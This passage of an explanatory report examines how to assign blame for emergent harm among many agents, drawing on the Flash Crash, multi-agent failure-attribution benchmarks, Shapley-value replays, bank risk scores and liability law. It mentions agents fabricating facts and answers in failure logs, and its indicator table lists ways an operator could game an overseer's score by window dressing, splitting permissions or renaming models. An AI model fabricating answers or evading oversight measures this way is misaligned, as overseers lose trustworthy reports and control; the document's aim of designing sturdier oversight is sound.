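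The fall centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Staff of the two US market regulators published the official report later that year, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

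The 9% rule tied the algorithm's selling speed to trading volume, which depended on everyone else in the market. If other programs doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the algorithm would sell twice as fast, even though no new buyers had arrived. So even an explanation that emphasizes one seller depends partly on how the programs interacted.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his house, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders that the trader intends to cancel, in order to move the price. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) puts Sarao's alleged profits at $40 million. One regulator's complaint, quoted in Nautilus, alleged that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but a person can commit spoofing without causing a crash.

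In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every change in the list of offers to buy and sell, millisecond by millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell offers far from the current price piled up, as one would expect from Sarao's orders. But on the days they sampled, offers that far away had almost no relationship with later prices. They concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it even if they had. Fortune (2016) noted that one of the three had been a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the two regulators behind the official report.

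Researchers found the official explanation of the crash consistent with the data, and built a simulation in which a large sale in a nervous market produces a similar crash. They couldn't rule out that some algorithms were watching offers priced far from the current price and left the market because of them.

The sale alone does not explain the whole fall. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used data on ordinary trades to estimate that a sale of that size should push prices down by 0.61%. The actual fall was 5.12%. They suggest that unusually fast selling made the difference, but call this speculative. Their formula is also rough. It predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of 1929, when the market fell by 25%.

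Even if both figures were exact, they would allow several answers to how much the sale contributed. If the sale would have lowered prices by 0.61% in a calm market, and the nervous market would not have crashed without it, then the sale adds 0.61 points when counted first and 5.12 when counted last. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, about 2.9 points, or 56% of the fall. The other 44% is attributed to the state of the market, for which no single trader was responsible.

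Kirilenko and colleagues studied how other traders behaved, using confidential data that identify the account behind each trade. The fastest traders kept trading in their usual pattern as prices fell, while slower market makers changed theirs. Together, these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Evidence in a third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019), suggests that the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets broke down. The large seller then had to rely on the buyers in one market.

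Most of this research supports the official account over the case against Sarao. But the studies are not fully independent of that account or of each other. The official report drew partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, and Albert Kyle co-wrote both that paper and the one on the size of the fall.

The end of the crash is also hard to explain. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund began arriving late as the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling them as late, and prices immediately started to recover. The five-second pause came at almost the same moment, so either the labels or the pause could have caused the recovery. The late reports could also have been a cause of the crash or just a symptom of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat the event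 and that researchers do not have the specifications of the algorithms involved. After more than a decade of work, experts have therefore narrowed down the explanations but not settled on one.

### Reading the logs

Research on AI agents mostly concerns a simpler event, in which a team of agents built for one task fails at it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 such failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models given the logs identified the same agent with at most 53.5% accuracy and the same step with at most 14.2%.

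The benchmark defines the right answer as the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the later steps changed accordingly. This is in effect a removal score for a single action, with a correct action as the baseline.

Newer methods are more accurate. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to list the visible mistakes in a log and trace which later steps each one influenced. A model then estimates how the outcome would change if the steps around the most suspect step were corrected, without carrying out the corrections. With the best language model for each type of system, this method found the right step in 53% of failures in automatically generated systems and 24% of failures in a hand-built one. The logs average about 9 steps for the first type and 52 for the second, so a random guess would be right roughly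 11% and 2% of the time.

Better records help too. Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this omission makes at least 21% of Who&When's failures impossible to attribute reliably. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes the inputs, prompts and design of each system.

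| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DCFA on generated systems | Not reported | 53.2% |
| Who&When, DCFA on the hand-built system | Not reported | 24.1% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

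These tests used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have overtaken them, so accuracy is probably higher by now.

Still, better models can't settle which agent is responsible when there is more than one reasonable answer. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under Who&When's rule, the first agent is responsible because its error came earlier, while under TraceElephant's rule the checker is responsible because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. The two benchmarks use different baselines, so the correct answer on one would be scored as wrong on the other.

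In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 logs, and the researchers kept the experts' disagreements. The experts differed about the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first. When the researchers asked language models for several answers about the same log, the answers covered many of the experts' views. The researchers conclude that the poor scores on earlier benchmarks came largely from how those benchmarks were designed.

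That is probably part of the explanation. But a test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass, and Chen and colleagues found that missing inputs lower accuracy too. Engineers may find In and colleagues' ranking of steps by how many experts blamed them the most useful output, because they can fix the steps in that order.

A more serious difficulty is that emergent harm may have no decisive error. In the jammed queue, correcting any one of the 95 agents leaves the queue jammed, so no agent meets Who&When's definition. In the overloaded service with loads of 60, 50 and 10, correcting either of the two agents with the largest loads prevents the failure. The rule would identify only the one that acted first, though the failure needed both.

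Wang and colleagues allow for errors that act together, but their method selects only the error whose correction helps most. In one of their examples, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, an orchestrator passed them on without checking, and an assistant made up an answer from them. The method selects the assistant's error. This is a sensible place to start a repair, but selecting one error is a poor way to divide responsibility if three companies run the three agents. With 95 identical agents, the method would produce a 95-way tie.

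The benchmarks also assume that agents take turns, so every log has a single order of steps. Agents that share a server act at the same time, and often no single log records all their actions. Wang and colleagues recommend using their method to assist human analysis, not to replace it. For emergent harm, a log reader seems most useful for listing suspect agents to test by re-running the event.

### Re-running with safe actions

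Tang and colleagues, whose sampling method came up earlier, applied the Shapley value to disasters in three simulated worlds where language models played all the agents.

| World | Agents | What they decide | Safe action | What counts as risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | Whether to work and how much to spend | Work, and spend 80% | Recent surprises in inflation |
| Market | 10 | Whether to buy, sell or hold ten share indices | Hold | Recent surprises in returns |
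| Social network | 20 | Whether to post, like or dislike | Do nothing | How widely the agents' beliefs differ |

In the economy, the forecast for each period is the previous period's inflation, and the surprise is the difference between the two. The risk is a running average that gives recent surprises the most weight:

New risk = 0.94 × old risk + 0.06 × (latest surprise)²

Experts set a risk threshold for each world, and an extreme event happens when the risk first exceeds it. Tang and colleagues take the risk at that moment, subtract the risk in a run where every agent takes the safe action at every step, and divide the difference among all the earlier actions. To do this, they start from the safe run and restore the real actions one at a time, in 1,000 random orders, re-running the simulation after each one. An action's score is the average change in risk when they restore it, and an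 agent's contribution is the sum of its actions' scores.

An average event in the economy involved about 340 actions, so 1,000 orderings of those actions require about 340,000 simulations. This is practical because the language models don't have to run again. The simulation replays each real action exactly as the agent took it and recalculates only prices, wages or beliefs.

That shortcut is also the method's main weakness, because agents would have reacted to the changes. Suppose someone replayed the jammed queue without the surge that started the failure. The replay would still send every recorded retry, although hardly any client would have had a reason to retry without the surge. The queue would stay jammed, and the surge would appear to matter far less than it did.

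To test their scores, Tang and colleagues replaced the three highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how much the risk fell. They did the same with actions chosen at random and by other methods. One of these methods, adapted from Zhang and colleagues' approach, uses a language model to score the actions from a log. Another, AgenTracer, also estimates what would have happened if agents had acted differently. The table gives some of the results, and a negative number means the risk rose.

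| Fall in risk after replacing three actions | Random | Log reading | AgenTracer | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, GPT-4o mini | −3.5% | 1.5% | 5.3% | 36.3% |
| Economy, Qwen-Plus | −86.4% | −70.6% | −69.7% | −32.1% |
| Market, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 0.3% | 44.9% | 17.0% |
| Market, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.3% | −0.1% | 25.5% | 46.2% |
| Social network, Qwen-Plus | 2.8% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 4.6% |

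With GPT-4o mini in the economy, the Shapley scores identified three actions out of hundreds that accounted for over a third of the risk, while log reading did little better than chance. Across all worlds and models, with three or ten replacements, the Shapley scores came first in 24 of 30 comparisons and AgenTracer in the other six.

The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley scores, because Tang and colleagues calculated them with the same simulator and safe actions as in the test, while the log reader had to predict what the simulator would do. The market results for three replacements are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under all five methods, so one of the two columns is probably wrong.

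For Qwen-Plus in the economy, replacing the three actions scored as most harmful with safe ones raised the risk by 32%, while random replacements raised it by 86%. One likely reason is that an action that is safe on average can still be disruptive at a particular moment. If nine agents have cut their spending and the tenth suddenly spends 80%, inflation may jump. The Shapley value also averages an action's effect over combinations in which many other actions are replaced with safe ones, whereas the test replaces only three. An action with a high average can therefore have no effect, or even reduce the risk, in the combination tested. An operator who wants to know which three actions to block should test groups of three directly and use the scores only to choose candidates.

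### Whether a few agents carry most of the risk

Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, though the evidence is weaker than it sounds. If the conclusion were true of real systems, overseers could concentrate on those agents.

They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent contributes everything. The averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.61. A value in this range does not necessarily mean that a small subset of agents contributes most. With ten agents, 0.5 could mean that one agent contributes 60% and the other nine share the rest equally, or that five agents contribute 20% each and the others nothing.

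Chance alone can also produce fairly high values. If each agent's contribution were drawn at random from a normal distribution centered on zero, the coefficient for ten or twenty agents would average a little under 0.4. The social network's averages, from 0.33 to 0.40, are no higher than that. The market's, from 0.43 to 0.51, are slightly higher, and only the economy's, from 0.46 to 0.61, look clearly concentrated. The calculation also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative, so an agent that did a lot to prevent the event counts as much as one that did a lot to cause it.

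Each setting had only five runs, all of which ended in an extreme event. The concentration figures varied noticeably between runs. For the replacement test, Tang and colleagues report only averages, so one or two runs could account for much of the 36% fall. It is also unclear whether the highest-scoring agents behave differently in runs without an extreme event, since the study included none.

One example may be more useful than the averages. In a market run with Qwen-Plus, a high-risk agent had instructions to invest for the short term, and a low-risk agent for the long term. If that pattern holds, the operator who wrote the instructions is the one to ask about the risk.

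### A score for crashes on the road

Niu and colleagues also combine the Shapley value with safe actions, but they handle the other agents' reactions differently. They start from the recorded position of every vehicle at one moment before a crash and switch only one group of vehicles to the safest available action. They then assume that every vehicle drives as safely as possible from the next moment on, and they calculate the probability that a crash still happens. A group's value is the sum of these probabilities over all moments.

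Niu and colleagues tried this on three crashes from US government records, which they rebuilt in a driving simulator.

| Crash | Shares of responsibility |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian while another car drives alongside | 1 for the car that hit the pedestrian, 0 for the other |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle | 0.5 for the car, 0.5 for the motorcycle, 0 for a third vehicle |
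| A car leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | 1 for the car, 0 for the truck |

The motorcycle gets half because its rider could also have stopped in time. Many people would put more of the blame on the driver who turned across the road, but the score depends only on who could have prevented the crash.

The calculations took between 2 and 88 seconds. The slowest covered three vehicles on a road of only eight squares, so larger cases would need the shortcuts that Niu and colleagues propose.

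Assuming ideal driving from the next moment on keeps each vehicle's share separate from what others did later, but it also removes the reactions that produce emergent harm. If a car brakes sharply on a motorway and ten others pile into it, perfect drivers might have avoided the pile-up, so the first car's braking would look harmless. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that chain collisions need further work. The jammed queue has the same problem. If every agent held back from the next second on, the queue would clear, so no single second's retries would seem to matter.

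### Letting the agents react

The most realistic approach is to change one agent's action and let the real models continue from there. Chen and colleagues have a model propose suspects and then re-run the system from the suspected step (last row of the log-reading table). This raised accuracy at identifying the right step only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. But each failure in their test was labeled with a single responsible step, so the results are weak evidence of how much re-running would help with joint causes.

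Live re-runs take more resources, and a single one is weak evidence because language models do not always respond in the same way. Suppose an outage recurs in 8 of 20 unchanged re-runs, and in 3 of 20 when the operator replaces agent A. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 27, so A may have made no difference. With 200 re-runs of each kind and the same proportions, the margin falls to about 8 points and the effect is clear. An operator with 95 agents could not do that many re-runs for every group, so a shortlist from the logs is valuable even if it is often wrong.

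### The records an operator must keep

An operator has to start recording before the event, because most of what a re-run needs is gone afterwards.

| Record | What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | The agent, operator and access key behind each action | Nobody can link an action to a responsible person, or see that 20 agents belong to one company |
| Messages | Everything each agent received and produced, including calls to tools and their results | An agent that followed a bad instruction looks the same as one that made a mistake |
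| Versions | The model, prompts, tools, permissions and connecting code in use at the time | A re-run tests a different system from the one that failed |
| Seeds | The random seeds and other settings that control how a model picks its words | Differences between re-runs may be due to chance |
| Environment state | Snapshots of shared files, databases, queues and server loads | The agents start from conditions that never existed |

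Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the agents' inputs are the most important records for reading logs. Withholding them reduced accuracy in identifying the step from 30% to 19%, while withholding the description of the system and its configuration reduced it to 23%. Inputs can be easy to capture. Chen and colleagues used software placed between the agents and the language model, which copied every request and reply and required no changes to the agents.

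Seeds are less dependable, because a model that runs on another company's servers may give different answers even with the same seed, and the company may withdraw that version. The operator should therefore store the outputs too, so that it can still do a replay like Tang and colleagues' if it cannot re-run the model live.

Snapshots have to go back far enough to cover the period when the risk built up. In Tang and colleagues' economy with GPT-4o mini, most of the risk had built up by about 30% of the way through an average run, long before the event. A log of the last few minutes would have contained almost none of the responsible actions. In the markets and social networks, most of the risk arose shortly before the event, so a short log would usually have been enough.

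Investigators also need to know the order in which agents acted. The futures data that Kirilenko and colleagues used record the time of each trade to the nearest second, with a sequence number to order trades within the same second. Aldrich and colleagues needed millisecond timestamps and relied on exchanges that set their clocks by GPS. If two operators' clocks differ by two seconds, an agent's reply can appear to come before the request that prompted it, and an investigator may blame the wrong agent for starting the failure.

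Unlike most groups of AI agents, the E-mini also traded on a single exchange, which could give the regulator a complete record of trades and the accounts behind them. When agents from several companies interact through a shared database or tool, each company holds only its own part of the record. The companies would have to agree on common identifiers and a common clock before anything went wrong, or the owner of the shared service would have to keep the record for all of them.

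## Choosing which agents to watch closely

With scores and records like these, an overseer can put stricter rules on the agents with the highest scores, or on every agent. Targeting restricts fewer agents, but it misses any dangerous agent with a low score. Bank regulators face the same choice. In *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015) worked out how good a score must be for targeting to be worthwhile, and neither of the two scores they tested came close.

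### When targeting pays

In their model, some banks are risky and the rest are safe. A risky bank can cause a crisis if it holds little capital, but not if it holds a lot. The regulator can require a lot of capital from every bank, or only from those that its score identifies as risky. The cheaper option depends on four quantities:

- Crisis cost: what crises cost per year, on average, if no risky bank has to hold extra capital.
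- Control cost: what it costs the economy per year if every bank has to hold extra capital.
- Risky share: the fraction of banks that are risky.
- Reliability: the fraction of risky banks that the score identifies.

Strict rules for all prevent every crisis, so they cost only the control cost. Under targeting, the regulator pays for extra capital at the banks it identifies and bears the crisis risk from those it misses:

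Cost of targeting = (1 − reliability) × crisis cost + reliability × risky share × control cost

Targeting pays if this is no more than the control cost. Solving for reliability gives:

Reliability ≥ (crisis cost − control cost) ÷ (crisis cost − risky share × control cost)

Danielsson and colleagues took their figures from a 2010 report by the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules. If crises do moderate lasting damage, they cost an average of 2.64% of output a year. Raising every bank's capital ratio to 15% would almost eliminate crises and cost 0.72%. If one bank in ten is risky, raising the ratio only for risky banks would cost a tenth as much, or 0.072%. The required reliability is then (2.64 − 0.72) ÷ (2.64 − 0.072), or 75%.

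The required reliability depends much more on the two costs than on the share of banks that are risky. It rises only from 73% to 78% when that share rises from one in a hundred to one in four.

| Cost of extra capital | Crises do no lasting damage | Moderate lasting damage | Large lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Basel estimate | 58% | 88% | 95% |
| Basel estimate | 11% | 75% | 90% |
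| 50% above the Basel estimate | 0% | 62% | 85% |

### How many risky banks the scores identified

Danielsson and colleagues tested MES and Delta CoVaR under generous conditions. They assumed that each score would rank banks perfectly with unlimited data, so the only errors came from the limited number of bad days.

For each year, the study ranked the 200 largest US financial firms by risk, using the previous five years of daily returns, and counted the top 20 as risky. The data ran from 1974 to 2012. To find out how much the ranking depended on luck, the study ranked the firms again in 1,000 alternative histories, each made by drawing blocks of about 40 days at random from the real one. A firm counted as proven risky if it was in the top 20 in at least 90% of these histories. The threshold was 90% because most US federal judges in a survey put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at that level or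 higher.

MES had an average reliability of 39%, or about eight of the 20 firms, and Delta CoVaR had 6%, or about one firm. When Danielsson and colleagues counted 50 firms as risky instead of 20, average reliability rose to 54% for MES and 21% for Delta CoVaR. When they counted only ten, it fell to 27% and 1%. Neither score reached 75% reliability in any year.

By their formula, targeting with MES would cost 1.65% of output a year and targeting with Delta CoVaR would cost 2.47%. Both cost more than strict rules for all (0.72%) but less than doing nothing (2.64%).

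The gap between the two scores is partly due to the test. Danielsson and colleagues estimated MES at the 5% level, which leaves about 63 bad days in five years, and Delta CoVaR at the 1% level, which leaves about 13.

### How far the result holds

Supervisors can combine scores with judgement, but Danielsson and colleagues argue that it is hard to see how they would learn to judge a bank's contribution to systemic risk, since they can't observe it and live through few crises. A bank can also challenge a judgement that has no model behind it. The argument about learning seems right for a bank's total contribution, but supervisors can recognise some particular weaknesses, such as heavy reliance on loans that lenders can withdraw overnight, without having seen many crises.

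Another reply is that extra capital may cost society very little, as the economists Admati and Hellwig have argued. That would strengthen the case against targeting, because there is more reason to apply a control to everyone when it costs little.

The model's sharp cutoff between risky and safe banks is a more serious weakness. The 20th and 21st most dangerous banks are probably almost equally dangerous, yet the model assigns a high cost to missing the 20th and none to missing the 21st. The scores did much better at the top of the list, where the highest-ranked firm was generally among the 20 most dangerous in over 90% of the histories. If the eight firms that MES identified accounted for about 74% of the total danger, targeting them would already cost as little as applying strict rules to all firms.

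The standard of proof also matters. Danielsson and colleagues require near-certainty because having to hold extra capital puts a bank at a disadvantage to its rivals. A regulator who could act on weaker evidence could put strict rules on the 40 highest-scoring firms instead of trying to prove which 20 are risky. With the Basel figures, this would cost less than strict rules for all firms if the 40 included at least 78% of the risky ones. The study does not show whether they would. But a longer list is an option between strict rules for every firm and strict rules only for those proven risky, and it is especially attractive when the stricter treatment is only an inspection.

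### The public score for global banks

International regulators took a middle course. All large banks face common minimum requirements, and the most important ones, called global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), must hold additional capital according to a public score. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) describes the score, which uses 13 indicators in five categories that each count for 20%. Most of the indicators come from the banks' own reports.

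| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Links | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, and securities issued |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments handled, securities underwritten, and trading volume |
| Complexity | Face value of privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad |

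For each indicator, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for the world's 75 or so largest banks. The score is the weighted average of these shares in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 3% of every total scores 300. Banks that score at least 130 go into one of five buckets, each with its own surcharge.

The latest list of global systemically important banks came out on November 25, 2026, and has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to the Chinese financial news report *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (第一财经, 2026).

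| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including Citigroup and HSBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed buckets. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG's will fall to 1%.

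The formula does not estimate anything from rare bad days, so it avoids the error that Danielsson and colleagues measured. A bank can also check the arithmetic. But nobody has shown that the five categories deserve equal weight, so a precise score may still measure the wrong thing. Since the score is a market share, it would not change if every bank doubled its derivatives, even though the system might be much riskier. It also concerns the harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, and it can miss smaller banks such as Silicon Valley Bank.

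Supervisors can also use judgement to add a bank that scores below 130 or move a bank to another bucket, with the Basel Committee's approval. The conditions are stricter for moving a bank down than for moving it up.

### Shrinking at the end of the year

Banks report most of the indicators as they stand on the last day of their financial year, a date they know in advance. A bank just above a threshold has to hold extra capital worth at least 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, which is at least $5 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of them. So a bank close to a threshold has a strong reason to shrink for a few days around the reporting date, a practice known as window dressing.

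Naylor and colleagues tested whether the score causes this, using confidential data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared 15 banks that usually scored no more than 40 points below a threshold with 55 that were above a threshold or far from one. Before the surcharges began in 2016, both groups held about 5% less in privately negotiated derivatives at year-end than in the quarters on either side. Afterwards, this year-end dip stayed about the same for the 55 banks but grew to more than 20% in 2019 for the 15 just below a threshold.

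After adjusting for size, country, business model and capital, Naylor and colleagues attribute an extra dip of 8 percentage points to the score. That amounts to about €30 trillion in face value, or 5% of the world total, and accounts for about half of the year-end dip. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), gives a range of 3% to 5%.

This is good evidence because it is hard to think of anything else that began in 2016 and affected only banks just below a threshold. The evidence is weaker for the last two years, when the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The result for repos, a form of short-term secured borrowing, was only marginally significant.

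Banks' representatives dispute the finding. The IIF (2024), a global association of financial firms, sees only a remote possibility that banks can manipulate their scores, since each score depends on what other banks do and no single indicator affects it much. The second point is partly true. If a bank with 10% of the derivatives total cut its holdings by a fifth while other banks' holdings stayed the same, its score would fall by only about 12 points. But that would be enough to bring a bank that was 5 points over a threshold back under it, which fits the finding that the banks near a threshold cut the most. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, found no clear case for systematic window dressing in US data from 2018 to 2023. Those data start after the surcharges did, so they can't show whether the surcharges changed anything.

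The practice also affects which banks are listed. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that year-end dips lowered capital requirements for up to 13 European banks between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of those banks off the list.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values. Some evidence supports averaging. Research reviewed by Naylor and colleagues found that European banks, which could report their leverage for a single day, withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end much more than banks that had to report daily averages. The US Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal in the Federal Register includes averaging and smaller jumps between surcharge levels. By December 1, 2026, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

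### MetLife's challenge

A company can also fight its designation in court. The insurer MetLife sued after the US council that Congress created in 2010 designated it as systemically important. Danielsson and colleagues, writing while the case was open, quote MetLife's complaint that the label would put it on "an uneven playing field with its competitors".

In 2016 a federal court in Washington invalidated the designation, a decision that the Joint Trades Coalition (2026), a group of industry associations, still cites in its comments on the rules. The court objected that the council had not weighed the costs of designation or assessed how likely MetLife was to become financially distressed. It ruled on the council's reasoning and did not decide whether MetLife's failure would endanger anyone else, so the decision is little evidence of whether a better score would have persuaded the judge.

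In 2026 the council proposed to build both requirements into its process, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains. It would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, according to the US Treasury, and would first offer companies a way to avoid designation. It would also try to deal with risky activities across the industry before designating individual companies. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to this order because the council can only issue guidance about activities, and other regulators may ignore it.

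Considering the likelihood of distress makes sense if the aim is to reduce expected harm, but it brings back the problem of predicting failure. An overseer required to show in early 2007 that AIG was likely to fail probably could not have done so.

Operators of AI agents will rarely fight an inspection, because it burdens them little. If the overseer plans to restrict agents, MetLife's case suggests that it should publish its criteria in advance, follow them, and estimate what the restrictions will cost.

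### The rule applied to agents

Nobody has measured the costs used in the rule for a real group of agents, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 agents, 100 of them risky. Without any controls, harm from interactions among the agents costs $500,000 a month on average. The platform is considering three controls. For now, we assume that any one of them would prevent all the harm if it covered every risky agent.

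| Control | Monthly cost per agent | Cost for all agents | Share of risky agents the score must identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on retries | $20 | $20,000 | 96% |
| A regular inspection | $200 | $200,000 | 63% |
| Human approval of major actions | $450 | $450,000 | 11% |

The platform should therefore cap everyone's retries unless its score is nearly perfect. Even a poor score, however, justifies targeting human approval. Whether to target inspections depends on how good the score is. If inspections prevented only half the harm, the required share would fall from 63% to 22%, because missing a risky agent would matter less.

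The rule leaves out false alarms, but they are easy to add. If a score identified 70 of the 100 risky agents, the 30 it missed would cost $150,000 and the 70 inspections $14,000. The total of $164,000 is $36,000 less than the cost of inspecting every agent, so targeting would be cheaper as long as the platform mistakenly inspected fewer than 180 safe agents.

A bigger problem is that the rule assumes harm falls in proportion to the number of risky agents under control, which is often untrue of emergent harm. In the earlier example, 60 agents had a flawed retry rule and the server crashed only if more than 50 retried at once. Controlling any ten of them prevents the crash, so a score that identified one in six of them would be good enough. But if a failure spreads by contagion, a single missed agent may start a large outbreak. Where results from re-runs are available, an overseer should use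 them in the rule instead of assuming proportionality.

There may also be no agent that is risky on its own. In the jammed queue, every agent's retry rule was sensible, so the natural remedy is to limit retries for all of them.

### What an overseer could observe

A public score for agents could copy the bank formula by using each agent's share of the platform's total for several indicators. Four indicators seem practical, though nobody has tested whether they predict harm from interacting agents.

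| Indicator | Where to find it | How an operator could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: what the agent can pay, change or delete | Access-control records | Split them among several agents that work together, or request them only after the measurement | Add up permissions across an operator's agents, and count the most they held at any time |
| Volume: how many actions the agent takes | Logs of the server or tool | Slow down on the measurement date, or pack many actions into one request | Average over the whole period, and count actions instead of requests |
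| Dependent agents: how many others use its output | Message logs and records of who reads shared files | Send everything through one intermediary, so that only one agent appears to depend on it | Follow the output past the intermediary |
| Shared model: how many other agents run on the same model | The operator's declaration, or the model provider's records | Rename the model, or retrain it slightly and declare it as new | Give the agents the same test tasks and compare their mistakes |

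An operator could lower its agent's Delta CoVaR by making the agent fail at random, but random failures would not change any of these four indicators. However, window dressing would be much easier for agents than for banks, because software can slow down for a minute and then catch up. Logs make continuous measurement easy, so an overseer has no good reason to rely on a single date. If oversight increased gradually with the score instead of jumping at a threshold, operators would have much less incentive to keep their agents just below it.

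Averaging the indicators could hide a danger. Suppose an agent is the only one that can delete a shared database, but it takes few actions, no other agent uses its output, and its model is rare. Its average score could be low even though one mistake would stop everyone's work. An agent that holds one of a few dangerous permissions should therefore be inspected whatever its score, much as supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130.

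The shared-model indicator is also awkward for ranking agents. If 600 of the 1,000 agents run on one model, the indicator raises the score of all 600 and gives no reason to inspect one of them before another. Ranking models separately and testing the most common ones directly is more useful.

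## Using shares to decide who pays

A court that orders a company to pay has to give reasons that survive a challenge from the company's lawyers, whereas an overseer who inspects the wrong agent only wastes a little time. Suppose the overloaded service also controls the freezers of a cold store, and its failure spoils $100,000 of food. The service fails when its total load exceeds 100, and the agents sending the loads are run by three companies, A, B and C. In case one, they send 60, 50 and 10. In case two, each sends 60. The cold store sues all three companies in both cases.

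In a negligence claim, the cold store has to show that a company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss. In a product liability claim, a defect in the product takes the place of the breach. The court then apportions the loss among the companies that are liable. Shares of harm therefore matter mostly at this last step, and a claim over emergent harm may fail before reaching it.

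### Duty, breach and cause

Courts in many countries recognise a duty not to damage strangers' property more readily than a duty not to cost them money. That helps the cold store, but not a shop that only lost sales in the same outage.

Breach is harder to show. If A had reserved a load of 30 and sent 60, its operator would probably be in breach. If the service published no limits and each company sent a normal amount, perhaps nobody was careless. A product claim is difficult for a similar reason. Srinivasan points out that the rules on defective components assume a manufacturer who chose the parts in advance, but an orchestrator may choose other companies' agents while it runs. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product it never specified.

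An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In case one, A and B are but-for causes and C is not. In case two, none of them is, because any two agents would have crashed the service without the third. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, discuss the classic version of this problem, in which two fires destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. US courts generally make an exception to the but-for test for such cases, and the NESS test would justify a similar one for case two.

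A but-for cause is also a proximate cause if it is connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible, which usually means that the harm was of a foreseeable kind. The company that sold A's operator its first computer may be a but-for cause of the outage, but it is not a proximate one. A and B could foresee that too much traffic might overload a shared service, but they might argue that they could not foresee freezers depending on it.

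Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong even if the first party was careful, as when an employer answers for its staff. If courts treated agents like employees, agent B's operator would answer for B's mistakes. But someone has to identify a mistake first, and an agent that behaved sensibly made none. Gabison and Xian add that hiring a contractor does not create vicarious liability, so agent A's operator might not answer for a subagent that another company runs.

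### When one company cannot pay

Suppose the court holds A and B liable in case one, with half the responsibility each, but B's operator is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which can then claim contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. Market-share liability is for victims who can't tell which of several makers of the same harmful product injured them. Each maker pays according to its share of the market. The table uses each agent's share of the traffic instead.

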